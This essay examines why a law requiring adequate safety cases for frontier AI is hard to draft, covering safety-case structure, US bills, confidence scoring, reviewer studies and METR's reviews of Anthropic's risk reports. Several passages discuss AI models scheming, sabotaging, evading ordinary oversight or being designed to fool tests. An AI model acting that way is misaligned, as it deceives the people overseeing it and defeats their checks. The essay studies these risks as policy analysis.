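# Why it is hard to write a law that tells adequate from inadequate safety cases for frontier AI

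## What a safety case is, and what a law that requires one must settle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, often because they cannot get a licence without one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal ones to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, a company in a dangerous industry mostly had to show that its designs followed detailed rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

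Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The fear is that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape their developers' control. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have turned to safety cases to show that a particular model is safe enough. One proposal would legally require a developer to have an adequate safety case before going ahead, meaning that the argument and evidence justify the conclusion that risk is below the limit. A long, well-presented document can fail that test. Legislators would then have to define "adequate" in the law, which is hard, or name someone to decide.

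Safety cases are easy to confuse with safety frameworks, which many leading developers already have. Twelve companies published one in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). A framework is a company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks. It typically names some dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. A safety case concerns one system. It can use the framework as support, but as Buhl and colleagues point out, showing that the company followed its own policy is not enough. The safety case must also explain why following the policy makes this system safe enough. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers from a model and may or may not amount to a safety case.

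### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch what each might contain for a model of the time. They meant this early proposal as an illustration and did not claim that a case built this way would be sound, even for near-term systems.

| Part | What it does | In the 2024 sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | State what "safe enough" means | The chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year |
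| Arguments | Break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it | The system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of several capability "red lines" |
| Evidence | Supports the smaller claims | Capability tests, expert advice on where the red lines belong, a report from outsiders who attacked the system to find weaknesses, a forecast of later improvements |
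| Scope | Fixes the conditions under which the argument holds | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff; the developer must write a new case once the model improves beyond a set margin |

Nobody can measure a one-in-ten-million yearly chance by watching a model that has existed for a few months, so the figure has to be inferred from the argument, which depends on several conditions. The red lines must cover every route to a thousand deaths and be low enough that a model below them could not cause that many. The tests must reveal whatever abilities the model has, including those that users will discover later with better prompts. If any of these conditions fails, the argument does not support its conclusion, even if the evidence for the others is flawless.

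The sketch uses an "inability argument", the claim that the model is safe because it is too weak to do the damage. Buhl and colleagues expected such arguments to stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent a dangerous model from doing harm, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have assessed it as safe. In 2024, nobody had well-established methods for supporting any of these arguments.

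A checklist shows that a developer did certain things, such as following a design standard or running the best available tests. A safety case has to reach a conclusion about the outcome and explain why the tests support it. It also treats the system as unsafe until the argument succeeds, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer. If the government had to prove danger before it could act, the same gap would help the developer.

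In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of the two. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers found the argument for the first claim inadequate. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited accidents as counterexamples. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost over $460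 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital because its loss reached the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, while Knight Capital's fell short. At CrowdStrike, one change got past the ordinary controls without anyone needing stealth. The objection would still stand even if every test result in DeepMind's second branch were correct.

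### What the law has to settle

People want a law built on safety cases because, unlike a ban, it could stop unsafe development while letting safe development continue. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but was writing for himself, describes how it might look within one country. Several companies still compete and keep secrets from each other. Before each next step of potentially dangerous development, a company submits a safety case to a government body that does not compete with them, and that body decides whether to approve the step. The regulator never controls the AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any.

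A law that requires safety cases works only if the body that judges them seldom makes two mistakes: false acceptance, which is approving an unsafe system, and false refusal, which is turning down a safe one. Carlsmith takes both seriously, and warns against demanding something like formal proof because delay has its own risks. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets "clear safety standards", but clear standards are hard to write.

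Any such law has to settle four things:

- who it covers, and at what point in a system's life;
- what the developer must submit;
- the acceptance test, meaning the words that say when a safety case is good enough or who decides that it is;
- what follows from a refusal.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would not require safety cases, but its drafters had to deal with versions of all four. (In September it was still in committee, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.)

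Coverage depends mostly on numerical thresholds. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across three years. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same computing threshold and a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company can work out whether it meets these thresholds, even if people dispute where they should be set.

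Choosing when in a system's life to require a safety case takes more thought. Feakins and colleagues complain that most writing on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, the case starts with the first design and lasts until the system retires. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering choices made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only part of the reason to believe it is safe. A law that required a safety case only at release would apply after developers had made most of these choices about a model. Legislators can also name earlier stages, including the start of training and use inside the company.

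A statute can also list what a developer must hand over, including all the information that reviewers of DeepMind's published safety case found missing. The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it purely as research.

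The simplest rule on refusal is that a developer without an approved case may not proceed. American drafters have instead left the burden with the government. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both bills reverse the safety-case presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise, which is a large political choice but not a difficult one to write into law.

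Under the FRONTIER Act, risk mitigation is acceptable when it is "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act treats harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not specify how sure anyone has to be that such an incident will not happen, or what would count as showing it. Copying the one-in-ten-million figure from the 2024 sketch into a statute would set a limit on the probability, but a reader would still have to decide whether the developer's argument establishes that the model meets it.

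Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*). If that is still true, a test that required one would refuse every frontier model. A looser test would approve models on arguments with known gaps, and the word "adequate" doesn't specify how much looser the test should be.

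### The argument in five premises

The difficulty can be put as a chain:

1. A law that lets only adequate safety cases through must separate adequate cases from inadequate ones.
2. No list of features written in advance does this reliably.
3. So someone must judge each case.
4. That person needs skill, information and independence, and must keep judging as systems change.
5. A statute can secure these only in part.

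Legislators can avoid the first premise by asking for less. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the state's frontier AI bill, written before the final amendments, noted that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. A law like that requires companies to explain their plans but gives nobody the job of rejecting a bad explanation.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A list does catch some things, and a form with a box for the definition of severe harm would have exposed that gap in the DeepMind case. But it is hard to imagine a form that would have turned up the CrowdStrike counterexample, because someone had to doubt the claim about human oversight and go looking for one. Replacing a safety case's argument with a set of tests does not obviously help either. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, an essay in favour of an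 international halt, argues that there is no suite of tests an AI could pass to show that it would not "go rogue", and that developers can design an AI to fool any particular test. Even supporters of lighter regulation share some of this pessimism. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act, says that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place "won't work".

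Fixed rules do have advantages. They are usually cheaper to comply with, easier for outsiders to check, and more consistent in how they treat companies. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regulators could turn the best practices from safety cases into precise rules as the frontier moves on. Feakins and colleagues dislike a similar proposal to turn safety arguments into fixed standards, because flexibility was the reason for using safety cases. Even if the conversion works, the rules would arrive for models that are no longer at the frontier. The second premise seems most likely to hold for the newest systems, which are the ones such a law is mainly about.

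If lists fail, the third premise follows, as the FRONTIER Act illustrates. Under the Act, private verification organisations would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. But to license a verifier, a Commerce Department official would first have to find that every element of the verifier's plan is itself "adequate", so the official would have to make the same kind of judgement.

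The DeepMind review shows some of what a reviewer needs. Six people spent about four person-months on one published case, with little access to the company, and the case left out much of what they wanted to know. They also noticed that the case could become outdated as the developer improved its models. Situational awareness and some of the abilities underlying stealth make a model more useful, so a company will keep working to strengthen them, even though the last model was safe because it lacked them. An approval may therefore be little evidence that the company's system is still safe a few months later.

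The fifth premise is a matter of degree, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill contains substantial measures to make it less true. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, demonstrate independence from the AI industry, list their staff's technical qualifications and explain how their methods will keep up with the technology. The official could convene expert panels for advice on licences. The official would also have to revoke a verifier's licence on finding that new technology had made its methods obsolete, which works only if someone at the Commerce Department can tell when that has happened.

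## What makes a safety case adequate

Whether a safety case is adequate depends on at least six questions. A reviewer can have good reason to reject the case if the answer to any one of them is no.

- Is the risk limit right?
- Does the case cover all the serious hazards?
- Does the conclusion follow from the claims beneath it?
- Is the evidence strong and relevant?
- How confident can anyone be in the result?
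- Does the stated scope match how people will use the system?

The limit in the 2024 sketch counts only events with 1,000 or more deaths. A developer could prove beyond doubt that a model met this limit even if the model was likely to cause an accident with 900 deaths every year, so a flawless argument can still rest on the wrong limit. Buhl and colleagues note that other industries often use two limits. Risks above the upper one are unacceptable, risks below the lower one need no more work, and companies must reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Safety cases for self-driving cars often argue instead that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Evidence alone can't settle which limit to use, because the choice depends on how much risk people will accept for the benefits.

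A safety case that sets a sensible limit on risk can still fail if it misses a hazard. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. A safety case could have been right about every reaction the designers considered and still have failed because it omitted this one. People do not yet agree on which hazards a safety case for frontier AI should cover. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides.

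A conclusion can fail to follow from good data. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Its staff counted the bullet holes in planes that came back, and among the parts they named, the fuselage had the most per square foot (1.73, against 1.11 for the engine). This did not mean that the fuselage needed the armour, because the counts came only from planes that had survived and so showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. Planes hit badly in the engine had mostly not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting armour where there were no holes.

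In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby set out a stricter way of building safety cases and give an example in which the evidence is at fault. A developer relies on a program that checks whether each test of a system came out right, and justifies this by showing that the checker worked well on the system's previous version. The requirements have since changed slightly. The checker would have the same record whether or not it can handle the new requirements, so the record is no evidence that it can. One way to measure the weight of evidence is to divide the probability of seeing it if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and take the logarithm. Here the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is one and the weight is zero.

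Evidence can also be relevant and accurate but too weak to support the claim. Aviation rules imply that a critical system on an airliner should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Suppose a developer's whole case is that the system ran for 10,000 hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other evidence, the chance that it runs another 10,000 hours without failing is only about 50%. Demonstrating the required rate by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Yet the same 10,000 hours might be enough to begin flying if the engineers already had strong reasons to think the software contained no critical faults. The weight a reviewer gives the test record therefore depends on how well the reviewer thinks the engineers understood the system.

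A safety case may be inadequate because its scope is too narrow. A search routine in the standard Java library had been in use for nine years before someone found a bug that appeared only with very large lists. A safety case that assumed lists of ordinary size would have been correct, but it would not have covered very large ones. Similarly, an AI developer might show that a model is safe on the developer's own website, where staff watch for misuse, and then publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The staff could not monitor other people's copies, so the safety case would not cover them.

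A legislature can set the risk limit in advance and forbid use outside the scope the developer stated. But someone has to read each safety case to judge whether its list of hazards is complete, its reasoning is sound and its evidence is good enough, because the answers depend on the particular system.

### Safe systems, sound cases and compliant documents

The law is meant to make systems safe, but a regulator receives a document, and a reviewer tries to judge whether the argument in it is sound. It is easy to confuse a safe system, a submitted document and a sound argument with one another.

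A system can be safe even if its safety case is inadequate. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, began running, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Its safety report drew on an analysis that put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, observers would be found only on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. If they were right, the collider had been safe all along, but its safety report had not shown this.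 A regulator who noticed the gap earlier would have been right to send the report back, even though this would have delayed a safe machine.

Buhl and colleagues also note that people might have good reasons to think a system is safe but be unable to write them down easily. They find this hard to imagine in practice.

The argument can also be sound when the system is unsafe and the document breaks the rules. For example, an engineer might write a letter correctly showing that a dam has less than a one-in-fifty chance of collapsing each year, which is the limit its owner chose. The argument would be sound, but the dam would still endanger everyone downstream, and the letter would have none of the sections that the regulations require.

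A document can meet every formal criterion even when the work behind it is poor. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), give an example in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examine a method for rating a hazard log, the record of what could go wrong with a system and what engineers have done about it. The method checks whether different people wrote and verified the log, whether the file names their manager, whether there are attendance records for hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers whom everybody knows to be incompetent. The two work separately under a named manager, attended the workshops, and have personnel records with plenty of information showing that they are incompetent. The log meets every criterion, so the method can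 rate it as highly trustworthy without anyone having lied.

Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that have become a formality "paper safety". A statute can easily require that a safety case exist, but it is harder to require that its argument be sound, partly because nobody can be certain that an argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that fallible people cannot know that the premises are true, and can only aim for a belief that no credible new doubt would overturn. Lord Kelvin, for example, used the best physics of his time to estimate, wrongly, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. Similarly, a reviewer can correctly judge a safety case on everything known at the time and still approve an unsafe system.

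### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the yearly risk of catastrophe is one in ten million. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. The risk that people face also includes the possibility that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in 1,000 if it is. The first term of the sum is then just under one in ten million, and the second is one in 1,000 times one in 100, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about one in 100,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

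| Claimed risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 5 million |

Making the claim a hundred times stronger, as in the second row, achieves almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case, a physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth with a black hole. The physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

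A 1% chance of a flaw looks reasonable next to the error rates that Ord and colleagues collected, though none of those rates comes from safety cases. One statistical model of medical papers implied that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as the best. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Long arguments also have more places to go wrong. The strange-matter analysis took around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about a 0.3% chance of error overall.

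The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the one about the Brookhaven collider apparently did. But Ord and colleagues say that people have very little idea what number to use for this risk in the case of the Large Hadron Collider, and that it affects the total risk as much as the chance of a flaw does.

When a safety case claims a risk of one in ten million, an unknown flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is much higher, but hardly any lower, because the claim is already close to zero. If the claim were 30%, the true risk could just as well be lower. Any argument might be flawed, but a second, independent argument makes it much easier for a safety case to pass. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, which gives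 the third row of the table. The black-hole report for the Large Hadron Collider worked roughly this way. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't they would probably keep an electric charge (in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger), and that if they were both stable and neutral, dense stars would show the damage. Two arguments that rely on the same tests would not lower the chance of failure as much, since a flaw in the tests could undermine both.

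If a law limits the claimed risk to one in ten million, a developer can comply with a figure that is a hundred times too low. If it limits total risk, then on the assumptions in the first row, the chance of a flaw in the argument has to be below one in 10,000. That is at least ten times lower than the estimated retraction rate for medical papers, and hardly any single argument would meet that standard. Under either limit, the two most important numbers come from somebody's judgement.

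### Confidence scores

Much depends on how likely a safety case's argument is to be right, so a law could require that likelihood to be calculated and set a minimum. One advantage of numbers is that they are less ambiguous than words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried scoring part of a safety case for the claim that a model was too weak to help with serious cyberattacks. They gave each component of the argument a probability and combined these into an overall score. The fragment had only seven components, but all of them had to hold, so 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 70%. They suspected that such high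 confidence would be very hard to reach where it depends on predictions about the future, and harder still for a complete case. Even 95% confidence in the overall claim leaves a 5% chance of being wrong. If a flawed argument means a one-in-1,000 risk, as assumed earlier, that chance alone contributes a risk of one in 20,000.

Those results depend on how the method combines the pieces. Barrett and colleagues noted that several different arguments for the same claim might do better than a chain in which every step must hold. They had used two formulas from Assurance 2.0, one that multiplies the probabilities and one that adds up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented both formulas, stopped recommending them for general use because the scores always came out very low and depended little on what the argument was. Perversely,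 deleting a section of the argument along with its evidence also raises the score, so somebody has to notice that the remaining argument no longer works.

Graydon and Holloway had already examined 12 scoring methods by other researchers. They slightly changed the inventors' examples to look for absurd results, and found some for nine of the methods. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that was not suited to this test.

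One test of a method for scoring safety arguments used an imaginary system with 21 hazards, each with good evidence that engineers had dealt with it. The method scored the safety claim at 0.801. When the evidence for one hazard was made almost worthless, the score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable because the 20 good results outweighed the bad one. An engineer would want to investigate that hazard before anyone used the system. Relabelling 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single hazard then cut the score to 0.079, which made the argument unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence about it had not changed.

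With another method, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from about 90% to 86%. Graydon and Holloway also complained that few of the methods' inventors explained how to use a score to make a decision. A reader who learns that a case scores 80% does not know whether that is far too low, just enough or plenty. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown any of the methods to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

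Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their newer method avoids these failures because people calculate a score only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the objections. A reviewer would have rejected the claim about the badly handled hazard, so no one would have calculated a score. This seems right, but the method works here because a person has already caught the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their new formulas, like most others, are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many.

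Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on relabelling is less convincing. In their example, an argument rests on two claims, held with 95% and 50% confidence, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, since an argument usually divides naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence anyway. That may be true among engineers who want an accurate assessment, but a developer whose licence depended on reaching 90% would have a reason to choose divisions that raised the average to that level.

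They do not propose using the scores that way. Their 2024 paper described the absolute values as having little significance, and recommended the calculations for comparing arguments and finding weak spots. A legal minimum would depend on those absolute values.

### Searching for defeaters

The main work in Assurance 2.0 happens before anyone calculates a score. The developer has to write each step of the argument so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller claims are. Someone who argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with hazards A, B and C must therefore add and support a claim that there are no other hazards. This rule would have made the Castle Bravo designers state in writing that they had left out nothing important, which a critic could then have challenged, though it would not have told them about lithium-7.

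Critics then look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. Some show that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, as with the test checker's record on an older version. Others contradict the claim, as the CrowdStrike outage contradicted DeepMind's assumption about what people under ordinary oversight could do.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which a developer claims a system is reliable because it passed a certain number of tests. A critic points out that almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures along the way. The developer has to change the claim to an unbroken run of successes with no other failures, and check that the records support it. The critic then asks how anyone knows the tests were judged correctly, so the developer has to add a branch of argument about the test checker. The case is now longer and its claim is narrower,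 but it is much harder to refute.

Software helps keep track of a safety case's claims and the doubts about them. Once a critic attaches a doubt to a claim, the program marks that claim, and everything that depends on it, as unsupported. The developer can refute the doubt, fix the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as too small to matter, which requires showing that the consequences of being wrong are tolerable. The program can also check that the parts of the argument connect and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. It cannot check whether a step makes sense. Bloomfield and Rushby leave that to human readers, and the program treats each step as sound until a reader objects.

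An argument with no objections may be excellent, or its reviewers may not have looked hard enough for flaws. Developers tend to look for support for what they already believe, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a separate team the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. To succeed, that team needs only one strong defeater, which is a reason to doubt the safety argument. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to take part.

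Counting the defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety argument) that a developer has answered would be a poor test, because weak ones are easy to produce. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and proposes a standard record for each defeater that includes the reasoning, its assumptions and how much the defeater could weaken the safety argument. The recorded reasoning matters most when a developer dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can use it to check whether the dismissal was fair.

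A law could require outside critics, a team that argues the opposite case, and a written reason for dismissing each doubt. It would still need to set a point at which the search for doubts may stop. Bloomfield and Rushby set that point where no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, but somebody has to decide which doubts are credible.

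## How well expert reviewers tell sound safety cases from weak ones

Researchers have hardly ever measured how well experts find the flaws in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most people who use them think they do. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven claimed benefits of such cases, with evidence for and against them. Users' satisfaction is some evidence that safety cases work, but a legislator can't learn from it how many bad cases get past a competent reviewer.

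In a small 2006 study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues counted flaws in three real safety cases, chosen from eight that were publicly available. The first supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for an underground store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and the third was for running Europe's air traffic as one system. Two of the four researchers read each case separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then compared notes.

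| Safety case | Length of the part they read | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Marked by both | Separate flaws in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Europe-wide air traffic | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two reviewers had only eight of the 45 flaws in common. Part of the gap comes from how they counted a bad inference that the aircraft separation case used repeatedly. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked it every time. But counting that inference only once leaves 15 flaws, of which the reviewers shared one, so their agreement is even lower.

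Some of the flaws look obvious once pointed out. The aircraft separation case gave four reasons to believe that the design of the pilots' training was valid. Three of them were only that someone had specified some part of the training, which is no reason to think the training was any good. Both reviewers noticed that one version of the Europe-wide argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

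Low overlap between two reviewers suggests that a third would have found more flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of flaws they both found gives the same kind of estimate for the total number of flaws. For the Europe-wide case this gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws, six more than the two reviewers found between them in two pages. The true number would be higher if some flaws are much easier to spot than others, because both reviewers would tend to find the easy ones. It would be lower if some of what they marked was not really a flaw.

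The study had no answer key, so nobody could check that. It also provides little evidence about specialists, because Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow, and examined the form of the arguments rather than whether the systems were safe. Two of the three cases were preliminary. A nuclear engineer would surely notice things about a waste store that a computer scientist would miss, but it is less clear that the engineer would be better at noticing when a reason is irrelevant to its conclusion. Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found the greater variety of flaws in the aircraft separation case.

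To help people without such training, the researchers listed 33 fallacies that turn up in safety arguments, such as claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has found any. They planned controlled trials to see whether the list helped. Students and engineers, some with the list and some without it, would mark which arguments in a set were fallacious. Because each argument has a known right answer, such a trial can measure both false acceptance and false refusal. But experimenters can only plant flaws they have thought of, which would have ruled out the lithium-7 error in a test for the designers of Castle Bravo.

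The list also leaves out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments contain none. That may be fair for engineers planning a waste store, but a developer whose next model depends on approval has more reason to mislead.

Software might do some of this reading. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) point out that people review safety arguments by hand and that the expertise is expensive, and they propose automating the search for fallacies. Language models now make this much easier to try. Anthropic has already done something similar. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well find real mistakes, but its approval would be worth least if the company were wrong and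 its models were misaligned.

### Whether arguing for safety makes people worse at judging it

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the problem starts before any reviewer sees the safety case. In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation, she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to trust it too much. For example, an engineer asked to show that a valve is safe will collect reasons why it holds and can stop when there seem to be enough, while an engineer asked to show that it is dangerous will ask what happens if it sticks or if someone fits it backwards. Leveson wanted safety analysis to look for dangers in this way.

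Her objection matters for the law because a reviewer starts from the claims the developer chose to make, and can easily check those without asking what is missing. In the 2006 study, only five of the 45 flaws were omissions of key evidence, and only one of the two reviewers noticed each of them. The safety cases may have left little out, but the result could also mean that readers are better at criticising what is on the page than at noticing what isn't.

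The usual reply is that independent critics can correct the bias, and Bloomfield and Rushby's separate team, whose job is to argue that the system is unsafe, would do what Leveson asks for. Independent critics do find problems that a safety case's writers missed. In the aircraft separation case, a second reader nearly doubled the number of flaws found, and it was outsiders who raised the CrowdStrike outage as an objection to DeepMind's safety case. These examples don't show whether critics find enough of the problems, and critics can hardly search for counter-evidence in data that the developer keeps to itself.

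AI researchers disagree about how writing safety cases affects the people who write them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that it would harm researchers' thinking, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He would have them write risk reports instead and collect whatever evidence bears on the danger. Joshua Clymer, who has worked on AI safety cases, says that thinking about them improved his own understanding, for instance of problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once many people use a model. Neither has measured the effect, and both could be right, since Clymer is describing what a careful person learns from the exercise and Greenblatt is describing what it may do to a company's staff.

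### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from their developers, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments repeatedly since October 2025. These reviews are about the closest anyone has come to a real-world test of expert review for frontier AI. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

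The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial report which concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions and provided further evidence in writing and in conversation when METR asked for it. METR judged the redactions justified on balance, and both sides revised their documents several times during the review.

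Revising a report during the review removes mistakes before anyone relies on them, but it also makes the reviewer harder to assess, because outsiders see the corrected version and can only partly tell what the reviewer caught. METR also warned that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

METR next reviewed a report on sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version of 11 February 2026 and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

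A harsher review came in May 2026, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. One problem was the report's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR revised its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, but its verdict stayed the same.

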